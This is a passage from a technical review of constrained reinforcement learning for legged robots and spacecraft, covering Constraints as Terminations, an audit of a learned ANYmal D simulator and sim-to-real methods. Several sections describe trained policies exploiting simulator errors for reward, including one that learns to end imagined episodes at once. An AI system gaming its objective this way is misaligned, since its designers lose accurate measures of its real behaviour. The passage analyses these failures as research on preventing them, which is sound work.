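Let the reward be 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that never breaks the limit has a value of 99. (The objective discounts even the first reward, so the total is 99 and not 100.) If the torso stays 2 cm outside the limit for ever, each step multiplies the weight by $0.99 \times 0.9375 \approx 0.928$, and the value falls to

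$$\frac{0.928}{1 - 0.928} \approx 13 .$$

The agent loses much less for a single violating step, 6.25 percent of 99, or about 6.2. It can still come out ahead from a brief violation if that step earns more than about 6.7 in extra reward. The threshold is higher than 6.2 because the penalty also reduces the extra reward.

This is not always a fault. If a robot trips and can avoid a fall only by briefly dipping below its height limit, most designers would want it to dip, and the penalties favor that choice, at 6 for the dip and possibly 99 for the fall.

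The cap also limits the penalty. With a cap of 0.25, the worst possible violation on a single step removes a quarter of the robot's future reward, about 25 in this example. The penalty is very small for a robot with little future reward to lose, perhaps because it is about to fail anyway.

The penalty for the same violation changes as the agent improves. Once the running maximum has dropped to 2 cm, a 2 cm dip gets the full termination probability of 0.25, a penalty of about 25. If the agent improves until its worst violation is 1 mm, that violation also gets the full 0.25. The agent therefore has a reason to reduce its violations throughout training, whereas a fixed penalty per centimetre would shrink with them.

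### Why all-or-nothing termination teaches recovery badly

A simpler rule would set $\delta = 1$ whenever the robot breaks any limit. Every state outside the limits would then have a value of zero, whatever the robot did next.

Two robots have torsos 8 cm outside the limit, again with a running maximum of 8 cm and a cap of 0.25. One stays there, while the other moves back by 2 cm per step, so its violations are 8, 6, 4 and 2 cm before it is inside again. Under the graded rule, the first robot's value is about 2.9 and the second's is about 50. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both values are 0, so the agent can't learn from its reward that moving back is better.

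The problem gets worse with more constraints. Chane-Sane and colleagues gave Solo-12 more than 60 constraint terms, counting each joint and foot separately. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one of them, so under the all-or-nothing rule it gets no reward to learn from. In their tests, agents trained with that rule never learned to walk.

Hopper avoids this difficulty because its healthy range is simple and each episode starts inside it. An untrained hopper earns reward for at least a few steps before it falls.

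### The limits on Solo-12

The constraints on Solo-12 fall into two groups. The ones meant to protect the machine include these:

- no collisions involving the knees or base (the robot's torso)
- at most 50 newtons on each foot
- at most 3 newton metres of torque at each joint
- at most 16 radians per second at each joint.

The other group produces a natural-looking gait. The base may tilt by no more than 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and each hip may turn by no more than 0.2 radians. While walking, the robot should have two feet on the ground at a time.

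The tilt limit makes no sense on stairs, where the robot has to lean. The program therefore applies the gait constraints only where the ground around the robot is nearly flat.

Most of the constraints are "soft", with a cap that rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the agent can explore at first. Collisions and foot forces are "hard", with a cap of 1 from the start. When every constraint was hard, the robot again failed to learn to walk.

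Even a hard constraint, which has a cap of 1, gives $\delta = 1$ only if the violation is at least as large as the running maximum. If the maximum for foot force is 100 newtons over the limit, a step that exceeds the limit by 10 newtons has a termination probability of only 0.1. Collisions are binary, so each one counts as a violation of 1. The running maximum for collisions can't exceed 1, so every collision gives $\delta = 1$ and removes all the robot's future reward.

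Constraints as Terminations also tested a maximum height for the base, and the robot learned to walk in a crouch. This is the paper's closest experiment to the torso limits in earlier sections, but the paper presents it as a demonstration and doesn't report how often the robot broke the limit.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

In the first tests, on flat simulated ground, CaT's agents earned an average return of 683 and exceeded the torque limit at one or more joints 0.5 percent of the time. Agents trained with N-P3O, an algorithm that adds a penalty for constraint violations to its training objective, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time.

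Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested policies trained on rough terrain on a real Solo-12. The robot had to cross stairs head-on and sideways, a slope, and a 24 cm platform almost as high as the robot itself. Cameras around the room tracked its position, so the shape of the ground could be supplied to the policy without the robot having to sense it. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle, spread across policies from four training runs.

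| Version | Successful attempts | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gait constraints always on | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| CaT, walking speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| CaT, walking speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The robot that had to obey the gait constraints everywhere climbed the platform in only 17.5 percent of attempts. A tilt limit that suits flat ground prevents the movement that climbing requires. Tilt is the right quantity to constrain, but the limit should not apply during the climb.

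In its last version, "Constraints as Terminations" turns the task itself into a constraint. The robot had to stay within 0.2 m/s of the commanded speed, with a similar limit for turning. It succeeded in 85 percent of attempts to climb stairs sideways, compared with 42.5 percent for the version with a speed reward. But it exceeded the torque limit more often, 1.8 percent of the time compared with 0.3 percent.

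Some of that difference may arise because the version with a speed reward often didn't attempt to walk sideways over the stairs, and a robot standing in front of them needs little torque. A low violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate, as with the Doggo robot in Safety Gym.

These rates cover only torque. They show that a limit learned in simulation can largely hold on a real robot, but not whether the robot also stayed within its limits on tilt or foot force.

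### Budgets with a barrier

The main rival approach keeps the cost budgets of a constrained Markov decision process. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) used it to train four-legged robots for rough terrain. As Chane-Sane and colleagues describe it, the method adapts Interior-point Policy Optimization, an algorithm that adds a barrier to the objective. In its basic form, the agent maximises

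$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{k} \sum_i \log\big(d_i - J_{C_i}(\pi)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the budget for constraint $i$, $J_{C_i}$ is its expected total cost and $k$ controls how steep the barrier is.

With a budget of 25, the logarithm is about 2.3 at a cost of 15, −2.3 at a cost of 24.9, and falls without limit as the cost approaches 25. The penalty therefore grows before the agent reaches the budget, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian multiplier rises only after the agent exceeds it. But the logarithm is undefined above 25, so the basic method can't start from a policy that is over budget, as an untrained robot's policy often is.

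The algorithm has to estimate the expected cost of each constraint as well as the expected reward. This requires training extra neural networks or outputs, and earlier teams grouped similar constraints to limit how many they needed. CaT needs only the usual estimate of future reward, even with 60 constraint terms.

A budget, on the other hand, lets the designer specify how much violation is acceptable. CaT starts similarly, by requiring that the probability of breaking each limit should stay below a threshold $\epsilon_i$. But $\epsilon_i disappears when CaT recasts the problem as maximising the weighted reward. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$ instead, and can't tell from the formula whether a cap of 0.25 will lead to violations on 0.1 percent or 10 percent of steps.

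The comparison on flat ground doesn't settle which approach is better. N-P3O was the team's own reproduction of a penalty method, with techniques borrowed from Kim and colleagues and another group, so the comparison didn't directly test Kim and colleagues' algorithm. The team also had to turn two gait constraints into rewards for N-P3O because training was difficult otherwise.

### SoloParkour

The robot relied on external cameras in the first experiments. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) trained Solo-12 to climb, jump over gaps and crawl under obstacles using an onboard depth camera.

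Simulating camera images is slow, so training had two stages. The first stage used PPO and CaT to train a policy that received the shape of the terrain directly from the simulator. The second stage trained a policy that received only depth images. Half of its training data was new experience, and half came from two million recorded steps of the first policy's behaviour.

The running maximum in CaT changes during training, so a probability stored with old experience can become outdated. A violation that gave $\delta = 0.06$ when the program recorded it might give 0.2 later. The program therefore stores the size of each violation and recalculates $\delta$ whenever it reuses that step.

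The team also replaced each violation with its square root, which made the method less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose one robot's large violations keep the running maximum at 50 cm. With a cap of 0.25, another robot's 2 cm violation gets a termination probability of only 0.01, and the loss in the earlier example falls from about 6 to 1. With square roots, the probability is 0.05 and the loss is about 5.

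In simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit less than 4 percent of the time and its limit on base orientation less than 10 percent of the time on most levels. These figures leave out failed attempts, such as those where the robot fell or got stuck on an obstacle. When the team removed the constraints from the second stage, the robot got further through the courses but broke the limits much more often.

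On the real robot, the policy climbed a 40 cm step in 85 percent of attempts, jumped a 35 cm gap in 70 percent, and crawled under an obstacle 20 cm above the ground every time. Solo-12 stands 26 cm tall, so it had to lower its body to get under. It learned to crouch where necessary without a constraint on height, because it earns reward for moving forward and loses all future reward if its base hits something.

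In the hardware tests, the policy stayed within the motors' limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which may have damaged them. Chane-Sane and colleagues hadn't included the battery in either the simulation or the constraints, so training didn't penalize overloading it.

Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues have since combined CaT with imitation learning in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025). They use CaT to limit the force between the feet and the ground on Solo-12 and on a simulated humanoid called H1. They apply the limit while training a policy that produces basic movements. A second policy then chooses among those movements to carry out a task, and they report that the robot still stays within the limit.

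### Violations that remain

A robot can keep breaking a soft limit after training if doing so gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that designers should expect this and treat soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees.

A simulated four-legged robot with an arm was trained to walk to a target in lunar gravity and place its gripper there. The table shows how often it broke some of its limits during 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy ground, compared with a robot trained without any soft constraints.

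| Limit | With soft constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Base speed of 0.25 m/s | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints close to their normal pose | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Sliding of a foot on the ground | 2.52% | 4.27% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |

The constraints nearly eliminated excessive knee torque but only halved the time spent over the speed limit. "Constraints as Terminations" attributes this to a conflict with the task. Targets can be up to 2.5 m away, exactly how far the robot can travel in ten seconds at the 0.25 m/s limit, so by its account a robot that never broke the limit couldn't reach the furthest targets.

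That can't be the whole explanation, because the base only has to come within reach of the arm. If it could stop half a metre short, even the furthest target would require an average of only 0.2 m/s. The reward also encourages speed. The robot earns the most when its gripper is at the target, so if it arrives four seconds sooner, it collects that higher reward for four more seconds.

The robot never broke a hard constraint in these tests, but the constraint on its posture is very loose. The robot counts as fallen only when its body rolls or pitches by more than 90 degrees, so leaning at 80 degrees would satisfy the constraint.

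Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also point out that because only the largest termination probability is used, a robot that breaks several limits at once is penalized for only one of them. If excessive torque already gives $\delta = 0.2$, a height violation that would give 0.1 on its own adds no penalty. The advantage is that designers can add constraints without the penalties adding up until the agent has almost no reward left.

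Another criticism is that CaT weakens penalties in the reward, such as a penalty for using power, when the robot breaks a limit, because it multiplies the whole reward by $1-\delta$. If a robot receives 1 for its task and loses 3 for using power, its reward is −2, but a violation with $\delta = 0.25$ improves this to −1.5. The researchers replace each penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour, such as using little power.

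This corrects the sign, but a violation still reduces the reward for saving power, and with it the incentive to save. The important condition is that the total reward can't become negative. Chane-Sane and colleagues assumed this in their original method, and in SoloParkour they enforce it by adding 0.5 to the reward on every step and replacing any negative total with zero.

### One running scale for several phases

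The running maximum causes a more serious weakness. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues found it while training a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling object, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation (*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

While it grips the object, the spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 m/s. During the approach, it has to move at about 0.1 m/s, which exceeds that limit by 0.09. The approach therefore sets the running maximum at about 0.09. If the spacecraft later drifts 0.01 m/s too fast while gripping the object, the probability is only

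$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03 .$$

The limit has almost no effect in the phase it was meant for. The researchers solve this with two constraints. One limits the speed to 0.08 m/s at all times. The other limits it to 0.01 m/s but applies only while an arm is touching the object, so its running maximum reflects only speeds during contact. They also raised $p^{\max}$, the cap on the probability, from 0.25 to 0.5. With both changes, the same drift gives a probability of about 0.5. Separate scales alone would have given about 0.25, still nine times the original value.

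The second constraint must switch off completely when there is no contact. If it faded out gradually, a small part of each large violation during the approach would still enter the running maximum. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues report that training with a single constraint failed as they had predicted.

Legged robots could have the same problem. A robot that leans 40 degrees to climb a step could weaken the tilt limit it needs on flat ground. Solo-12 avoids this because Constraints as Terminations switches off the tilt limit on rough terrain, so the large angles the robot needs for climbing never enter the running maximum.

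The spacecraft stopped the object's rotation in 99.5 percent of 1,000 trials and exceeded the strict speed limit on 1.43 percent of steps. The researchers then tested it on objects that tumbled faster than any in training, raising the maximum rotation speed about each axis from 0.25 to 0.65 radians per second. The success rate fell to 79.8 percent, and the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit on 28.72 percent of steps. CaT acts only during training, so nothing corrected the policy in these harder cases. Even so, the object never collided with the body of the spacecraft.

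## ANYmal D: a learned simulator that does not predict falls

In every case so far, a physics engine computed the body's motion and a few lines of code checked the limit. A learned simulator replaces the engine with a neural network. The network is trained on recordings of a robot to predict the next state from recent states and actions, and a policy then trains on the predicted motion.

PETS, the planner behind HalfCheetah's cartwheels, also used learned predictions, but MuJoCo still determined its agent's actual reward. In a learned simulator, the predictions determine the reward and often when the episode ends. A rule that ends the episode when the robot falls therefore works only if the network predicts the fall.

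*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh is an independent researcher and did most of the work on a 2017 laptop.

### How the simulator decides that the robot has fallen

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes the original system. A network predicts the next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, which cover 0.64 seconds. Each prediction then becomes part of the input for the next one, for 100 steps (two seconds) per policy update.

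The state consists of 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. It doesn't include the body's height, so a designer can't apply a height check like Hopper's to the predictions.

Another part of the simulator predicts contacts and the end of the episode. During data collection, Li and colleagues end each episode as soon as the robot's base touches the ground, and the simulator learns to predict these endings. During policy training, a predicted ending counts as a termination. If the simulator never predicts an ending, the agent loses none of its estimated future reward when it falls.

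Singh found that the released code trains the fall predictor only on true states, whereas it also trains the state network on that network's own predictions eight steps ahead. In imagination, the fall predictor's inputs are predicted states, which it was never trained on.

### A recording without a fall

The developers released a recording of 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting. It contains ten 20-second episodes, and the robot resets exactly at the start of each, so the data must come from a simulation. The column that should mark the end of an episode is zero throughout.

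The zeros alone are weak evidence that the robot never fell, since the column doesn't mark ordinary episode endings either. The episode lengths are stronger evidence, because a fall would have cut an episode short and all ten lasted about 1,000 steps. A thigh touched the ground in only one row.

A fall predictor can't learn much from a recording without falls. With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, its error on each row is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a fall. A network that predicts $p = 0$ on every row therefore has zero error on the whole recording.

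Singh rebuilt the simulator, checked that its outputs and gradients matched the released code exactly, and trained it on eight of the ten episodes. Those eight contain 7,991 transitions, about 0.13 percent of the 6 million that Li and colleagues used. The released sample contains no falls, but their full dataset may well have, so the published method does not necessarily share this limitation.

### Falls in physics, but not in imagination

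To test the policies, Singh built a MuJoCo model of ANYmal D by hand. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, but policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80. Inside those simulators, the same policies fell in at most 1 of 512 episodes (0.2 percent).

The simulators also missed falls when they had accurate information. Given the robot's true history, they predicted a real fall within 0.2 seconds in 0 to 12 percent of cases. Singh also tested the simulator that the developers had released already trained, on data that no released file identifies. A policy trained in it fell in 10 percent of the 80 physics episodes, and the simulator missed all 8 falls. (Two policies from a later test of the same simulator fell in 37 percent of episodes on average.)

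Missing fall predictions are probably only part of the explanation. The state network likely also predicted steady walking in response to commands that topple the robot in MuJoCo. The reward that Li and colleagues publish penalises tilt, so a robot lying on its side would lose 5 per step, while perfect tracking of the commanded velocity earns at most 1.5. If the rebuilt simulators had predicted the tilt correctly, the policies would have had good reason to stay upright even if the episode never ended.

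The imagined returns fit this explanation. The three failed policies earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in imagination, compared with 2.07 for the policy trained in the released simulator. Part of the difference may come from an uncertainty penalty that the rebuilt simulators lacked.

The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded training data than those of the developers' policy. For the policy trained in the released simulator, the ratio was 1.9. That distance was presumably measured from the public recording, since the simulator's training data are unknown.

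Singh calls this model exploitation, meaning that the policy finds simulator errors that work in its favour. But the task also led the policies away from the data. Only 12.8 percent of the velocity commands in policy training were close to one of the 21 in the recording, so following the rest would have led to unfamiliar states even without exploiting simulator errors.

These results cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh ran nothing on hardware. The diagnosis of the falls is descriptive, with no decision rule registered in advance. The MuJoCo model is also imperfect. When Singh replayed the recorded commands in it, its error after 100 steps was larger than if it had predicted no movement at all. But the model's flaws are unlikely to explain all the falls, because the developers' policy walked in it.

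### Penalising disagreement

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, try to keep the policy away from states that the simulator doesn't know. Their simulator has five output heads, each of which predicts the next state. The heads should disagree most where data are scarce, so the reward becomes

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u ,$$

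where $u$ is the spread of the five predictions and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In their tests, a small $\lambda$ produced overconfident policies and a large one often left the robot standing still. A value of 1 worked well.

The penalty comes from an earlier method, introduced in *MOPO* (2020), which proves that the trained policy can do about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small, if $u$ bounds the simulator's error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that in practice the bound is only an estimate based on an ensemble of models.

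For the Robotic World Model, that estimate is much too small. Singh found that the spread ranked errors well after 100 steps, with a correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. To reach 68 percent, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100. Raising $\lambda$ could correct a constant shortfall, but no single value can correct the shortfall at both one step and 100.

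One cause is that the five heads share most of their network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Another is that the released code feeds the average prediction back to every head, which keeps their differences from building up. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage after 100 steps to 33 percent.

The 80 falls in 80 episodes don't show whether the penalty works, because those simulators had only one head and no penalty. Singh therefore trained a five-head simulator on the same recording, and trained two policies inside that simulator. In MuJoCo, one policy stood still and the other fell in every episode. Inside the simulator, every episode ended in a predicted fall by about step 17. Training a fall predictor on data without falls can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed falls, because the data don't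 constrain its predictions in unfamiliar states.

The penalty can even give the agent a reason to seek a predicted fall. In simulators that Singh later trained on MuJoCo data, the heads disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04 on average while the developers' policy walked, compared with 0.46 in the released simulator. If the code scales the reward and the penalty alike, perfect tracking would leave

$$1.5 - 0.46 = 1.04 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.5 - 2.04 = -0.54$$

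per step, before the smaller reward terms. In the second case, the agent gains by falling at once, as in Hopper with negative rewards. In one of these simulators, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training, because the policy had learned to end them at once.

### Writing the termination rule by hand

Earlier model-based methods often did not learn when an episode ends. MBPO trains a policy on short predicted sequences that start from real states, and MOPO amounts to one round of MBPO on a fixed dataset. On Gymnasium's walking tasks, implementations of both usually apply the task's own health check to the predicted state, so they can identify a predicted fall even if the data contain no falls.

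This approach assumes that the designer knows the rule and that the simulator predicts everything the rule needs. ANYmal's state contains no height, so the obvious substitute is a limit on tilt,

$$\theta = \arccos(-g_z) ,$$

where $g_z$ is the component of gravity's direction along the body's vertical axis, and equals −1 when the robot is level. A limit of 60 degrees would catch a robot that rolls over, but not one whose legs fold under a level body.

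The rule also depends on accurate predictions of the state. If the rebuilt simulators predicted that a toppling robot would stay upright, $\theta$ would remain small and the episode would continue. Before training any policy, a researcher could check this by giving the simulator the true history just before real falls and seeing whether the predicted tilt crosses the limit.

Short sequences leave less time for errors to grow, but they may end before a fall does. A body dropping freely from half a metre takes about 0.32 seconds to reach the ground, or 16 steps for ANYmal. In a five-step sequence, the agent would have to rely on its estimate of future reward to recognise the danger.

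### Recording falls

The most direct way to teach a simulator about falls is to include them in its training data, but recording a good policy collects them slowly. At one fall per 80 episodes of 20 seconds, the developers' policy would fall about every 27 minutes, and collecting a hundred falls would take about 44 hours.

Poor policies fall more often, but the falls can damage a real robot. Li and colleagues found that a policy learning online fell or collided more than 20 times on average, which is one reason they kept this training in simulation. They also argue that an immature policy's frequent falls provide data of limited value. That may be true for learning to walk, but a model needs examples of falls to learn to predict them.

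Li and colleagues faced a similar gap when they trained on about an hour of data from a real ANYmal, because the data contained no falls or collisions. They report that the uncertainty penalty alone didn't make learning fully stable. They emphasise the lack of contact labels and propose adding simulated data that has them. The simulated data could also include falls, without risking the robot.

To broaden the training data, Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo. About a quarter came from 22 earlier policies, many of which fell often, and some came from random motion. The simulator trained on this data predicted too many falls. The developers' policy fell in 15.5 percent of its imagined episodes, and in 26.6 percent after the simulator had trained twice as long. A later table in the audit gives 23 and 39 percent for the same two simulators without explaining the change, but all four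 figures exceed the 10 percent limit Singh had set.

This wasn't a fair test of whether recorded falls help. Singh's training loss gave too little weight to body tilt and vertical speed, which are especially important in a fall. The shorter training run also used about 658,000 windows of data, roughly a tenth of one pass through the dataset.

### Staying near the data

A designer could also train the policy only on velocity commands that appear in the recording. This would remove one reason for the policy to enter unfamiliar states, but the robot would follow fewer commands.

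However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a simulator's error doesn't necessarily grow with distance from the training data, because the network can generalise. It also finds that uncertainty penalties are better at detecting prediction errors than unfamiliar states. A policy that stays close to flawless walking also gets little practice at recovering from a stumble.

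### Testing the policy in a physics engine

Running each policy in a physics engine revealed the falls that the rebuilt simulators had not predicted. The designer therefore still needs the engine that the learned simulator was meant to replace, but only for testing.

The test also needs a suitable score. Singh compared the released simulator with eight compressed copies of it. Policies trained in the two copies most damaged by compression stood still, so they never fell, and they ranked third and fourth out of nine on physics return. Singh then added a score for following the velocity command. Standing still scores 0.069 on this measure, and the developers' policy scores 0.942.

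A simulator's prediction accuracy can't replace this test. Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on MuJoCo data and tested 18 versions. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. These policies trained for only 500 updates, so some might have learned to walk with longer training.

Running the developers' policy inside each simulator worked better as a preliminary check. How well the policy followed its commands there correlated at about 0.8 with the walking scores of policies trained in that simulator. But all the simulators were derived from the released one, and Singh warns that the check may only measure how much each one differs from it. The check also requires a policy that can already walk, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

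## Robots trained in simulation: finding exploits before transfer

Physics engines, like learned simulators, produce errors, and a policy that depends on those errors may fail on a real robot or damage it. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) attributes the gap partly to simplified models of the motors, ground and sensors, and partly to numerical errors from time steps, integration and contact solvers. Sims's twitching swimmers exploited numerical errors.

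Testing on the real robot would expose many exploits, but it may break the robot. Roboticists therefore try to keep exploits from increasing the reward during training, or to catch them in further simulations.

### Why the best policy's score is too high

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a bias that arises when an algorithm chooses a policy by its score in imperfect simulators. Let $\xi$ be one set of physical parameters, such as masses and friction, and let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with those parameters. The training program draws $n$ sets at random and looks for the policy with the highest average return,

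$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\xi_i) .$$

The simulation optimisation bias is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The left-hand term is the winning policy's expected score in the simulators that selected it. The right-hand term is the highest average score that any single policy could achieve over the whole range of parameters. The difference can't be negative, because in every draw the winner scores at least as much as the policy that is best overall, and that policy's scores average to the right-hand term.

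Suppose there are five equally likely simulators. A policy that performs the task as intended gets a reward of 10 in each. Another policy exploits an error in one simulator, getting 30 there and 0 in the other four. An algorithm that trains only on the faulty simulator picks the exploit, but one that maximizes average reward across all five picks the intended behavior, because the exploit averages only 6.

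In practice, the program draws simulators at random and may draw the same one twice. The table shows what happens on average in this example.

| Simulators drawn | Winner's score | Bias | Chance that the exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 36% |
| 5 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 26% |
| 10 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 12% |

The bias shrinks with more simulators, and Muratore, Gienger and Peters prove that adding simulators can never increase it. But the exploit is more likely to be selected with two simulators than with one, because a single faulty simulator out of two raises its average score to 15. A small increase in variety can therefore make the choice of policy worse even as the scores become less biased.

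The same researchers use this idea to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm finds the best policy it can for a set of simulators, then measures how far the current candidate falls short of that policy on the same set. If training on the faulty simulator alone had selected the exploit, a test on all five would show a shortfall of 4, so training should continue. Policies trained this way worked without further training on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Both devices are much simpler than a walking robot.

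### What domain randomisation leaves in place

Training over randomly drawn simulators is called domain randomisation. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors. Newer methods usually vary the simulator's parameters as well.

Averaging protects against an exploit only if the exploit's reward isn't too large. In the example, a policy that earned more than 50 in the faulty simulator would still win when averaged over all five simulators. In HalfCheetah, cartwheeling policies earned about 50,000 and running policies about 10,000, so a cartwheel that worked in only one of five simulators and earned nothing in the others would tie with running. Scoring each policy by its worst result in any simulator would reject that cartwheel,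 but would also make the robot as cautious as the least favourable simulator requires.

Randomisation also makes ordinary behaviour less efficient. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that the policy learns an average solution that doesn't suit any particular robot perfectly. Some newer policies lose less efficiency by estimating the parameters as the robot walks and adapting to them.

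Careless randomisation can create new errors. The 2021 review warns that very low masses can make the simulation numerically unstable. It also describes a stack of cubes whose sizes change during an episode. If the cubes keep their positions, they lose contact or overlap, and correcting this at every step creates artificial movement. Designers therefore usually draw the parameters once, at the start of each episode.

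The most serious limit is that this approach can miss errors shared by every simulator. If the exploit earned 30 in all five simulators, it would win by 30 to 10, and the stopping test would find no shortfall. A faulty contact solver could cause this, because changing the masses and friction does not change the solver.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, express this limit in terms of torque. They show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as keeping the original parameters and adding a torque,

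$$\tau_{\text{total}} = \tau_{\text{policy}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\, p) ,$$

where $s$ is the state and $p$ the new parameters. The engine's formulas determine what $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ can look like. If they treat a joint as rigid, for example, no choice of mass or friction will make it behave like a spring. Randomisation can be expected to cover the difference between simulation and reality only if some choice of $p$ reproduces it.

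*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the policy's loss on the real system can grow more slowly than the length of the task if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly. This is reassuring when parameters are uncertain, but it doesn't help with a fault that every simulator in the set shares.

*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) adjusts the range of simulator parameters according to the returns that policies earn on the real robot. A policy that did well in simulation only through an exploit would presumably earn a low return there. However, measuring that return requires running the policy on the robot, and the method can't repair the solver because it changes only the parameters.

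### Fitting the simulator to the robot

In system identification, the designer measures the real robot and sets the simulator's parameters to match, instead of randomising them. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) does this with a method called PACE.

In one method for matching a simulation to a real robot, researchers hold the robot's body still in the air, move all its joints back and forth at gradually increasing frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the joint angles. They then replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters. An evolutionary search looks for the copy whose joint angles differ least from the recorded ones. It fits four numbers per joint (inertia, damping, friction and a constant error in the measured angle) plus one delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints therefore needs 49 numbers, and the search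 takes 10 to 24 hours.

The team used these values to train walking policies without randomising the robot's dynamics, though they still varied ground friction, terrain and pushes. They used the method on three main robots and ten others. ANYmal's cost of transport, the energy it uses divided by its weight and the distance it travels, was 1.27, down 32 percent from the team's earlier results. The new policy was also trained with a new reward for saving energy, so better identification may account for only part of the improvement.

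Bjelonic and colleagues record the robot's motion in the air, avoiding all contact so that unmeasured forces don't distort the fit. A close match to this recording therefore doesn't show that the simulation is right about ground contact, where many simulator exploits occur. The fitted values can also compensate for effects that they aren't meant to represent. For one hip joint on a robot called Tytan, the fitted inertia was about four times the estimate from tests of a single motor.

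PACE also does not address the selection problem. The policy still trains on one model of the robot's dynamics, and if that model contains an error the policy can exploit for reward, the fitting procedure does not reduce that reward.

The method does include a direct safeguard for one state constraint, the range of each joint. The policy chooses a target angle, and a controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring. Near the end of the joint's range, the program changes a target $\hat q$ that lies beyond the hard limit to

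$$\hat q' = \hat q - \frac{q - q_{\text{soft}}}{q_{\text{hard}} - q_{\text{soft}}}\,\big(\hat q - q_{\text{hard}}\big),$$

where $q$ is the current angle. Suppose the soft limit is 1.0 radians, the hard limit is 1.2 and the policy asks for 1.6. At 1.1 radians, the program reduces the target to 1.4. At 1.2, it reduces the target to 1.2, so the spring stops pulling the joint into its stop. The same code runs in the simulator and on the robot. Unlike a penalty, it still acts after training, though a joint moving fast enough could still reach the stop.

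The policies needed only four reward terms: tracking the commanded velocity, saving energy, avoiding collisions and putting the feet down gently. Bjelonic and colleagues mention Eureka, which uses a large language model to design rewards, as an alternative to writing them by hand. Automation doesn't remove the selection bias. If a designer generates 50 candidate rewards and keeps the one whose policy does best in simulation, a reward that happens to encourage an exploit has a good chance of being chosen. The designer can reduce that risk by comparing the best candidates in simulators that weren't used to select them.

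### Random torques in place of random parameters

Cha and colleagues tried to cover errors that the simulator's parameters can't represent. At the start of each training episode, their program creates a small neural network with random weights. The network takes in the robot's state and outputs an extra torque of up to 50 newton metres for each joint and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. It is never trained and serves only to make the simulated robot behave differently in each episode.

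The method was tested on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg. All training took place in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on a graphics processor. One comparison policy was trained with ordinary domain randomisation, and another with simpler random forces that don't depend on the robot's state in the same way.

| Test | Domain randomisation | Simpler random forces | State-dependent torques |
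|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, parameters beyond the training range | 89.5% success | 77.9% success | 98.4% success |
| MuJoCo, springs added at the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
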